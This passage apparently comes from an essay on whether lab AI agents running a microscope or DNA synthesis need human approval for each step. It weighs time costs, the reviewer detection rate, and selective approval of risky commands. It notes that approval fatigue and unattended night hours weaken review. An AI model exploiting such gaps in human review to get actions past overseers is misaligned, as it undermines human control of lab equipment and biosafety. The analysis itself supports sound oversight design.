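Suppose a run needs 20 approvals of one minute each, and the reviewer catches 80 percent of damaging actions. If 5.7 percent of runs included a damaging action, which assumes that all of GPT-4o's instruction errors did damage, approval would save time only if each damaging action wasted more than about seven hours. If one in ten of those errors did damage, the threshold would be 73 hours. Most mistakes on an atomic force microscope probably waste less time than that, so this calculation supports Mandal and colleagues'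 decision not to have a person approve every step.

The laboratory can also require approval for only some actions. If all the damaging actions involve lowering the tip, a person can approve that one command and let the agent change the image width freely. With one approval per run, the threshold falls from 73 hours to under four, much less than the days of preparation lost when a sample is ruined.

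The one-minute estimate holds only if somebody is there to decide. At night, the agent might wait eight hours. In the automated laboratories that Sisson describes, people respond to faults instead of approving actions beforehand. This keeps the machines busy, but a tip that comes down at the wrong moment may not set off an alarm.

Time is also the wrong measure for some kinds of harm. Unlike a damaged microscope, a dangerous biological experiment can affect people who never agreed to the risk. The case for requiring approval for such experiments is strong, even if it slows the laboratory down a great deal. Turner reports that the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks has questioned whether AutoDNA has enough human oversight, though its demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, with no cells or animals.

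Both sides of the argument depend on *d*, and a laboratory shouldn't assume that it is high. Someone who has clicked "approve" 19 times may not read the twentieth request, in which case asking for approval delays the work without protecting the laboratory. The laboratory could measure *d* on a simulator by mixing a few wrong commands in with the agent's real ones and counting how many the reviewer stops.
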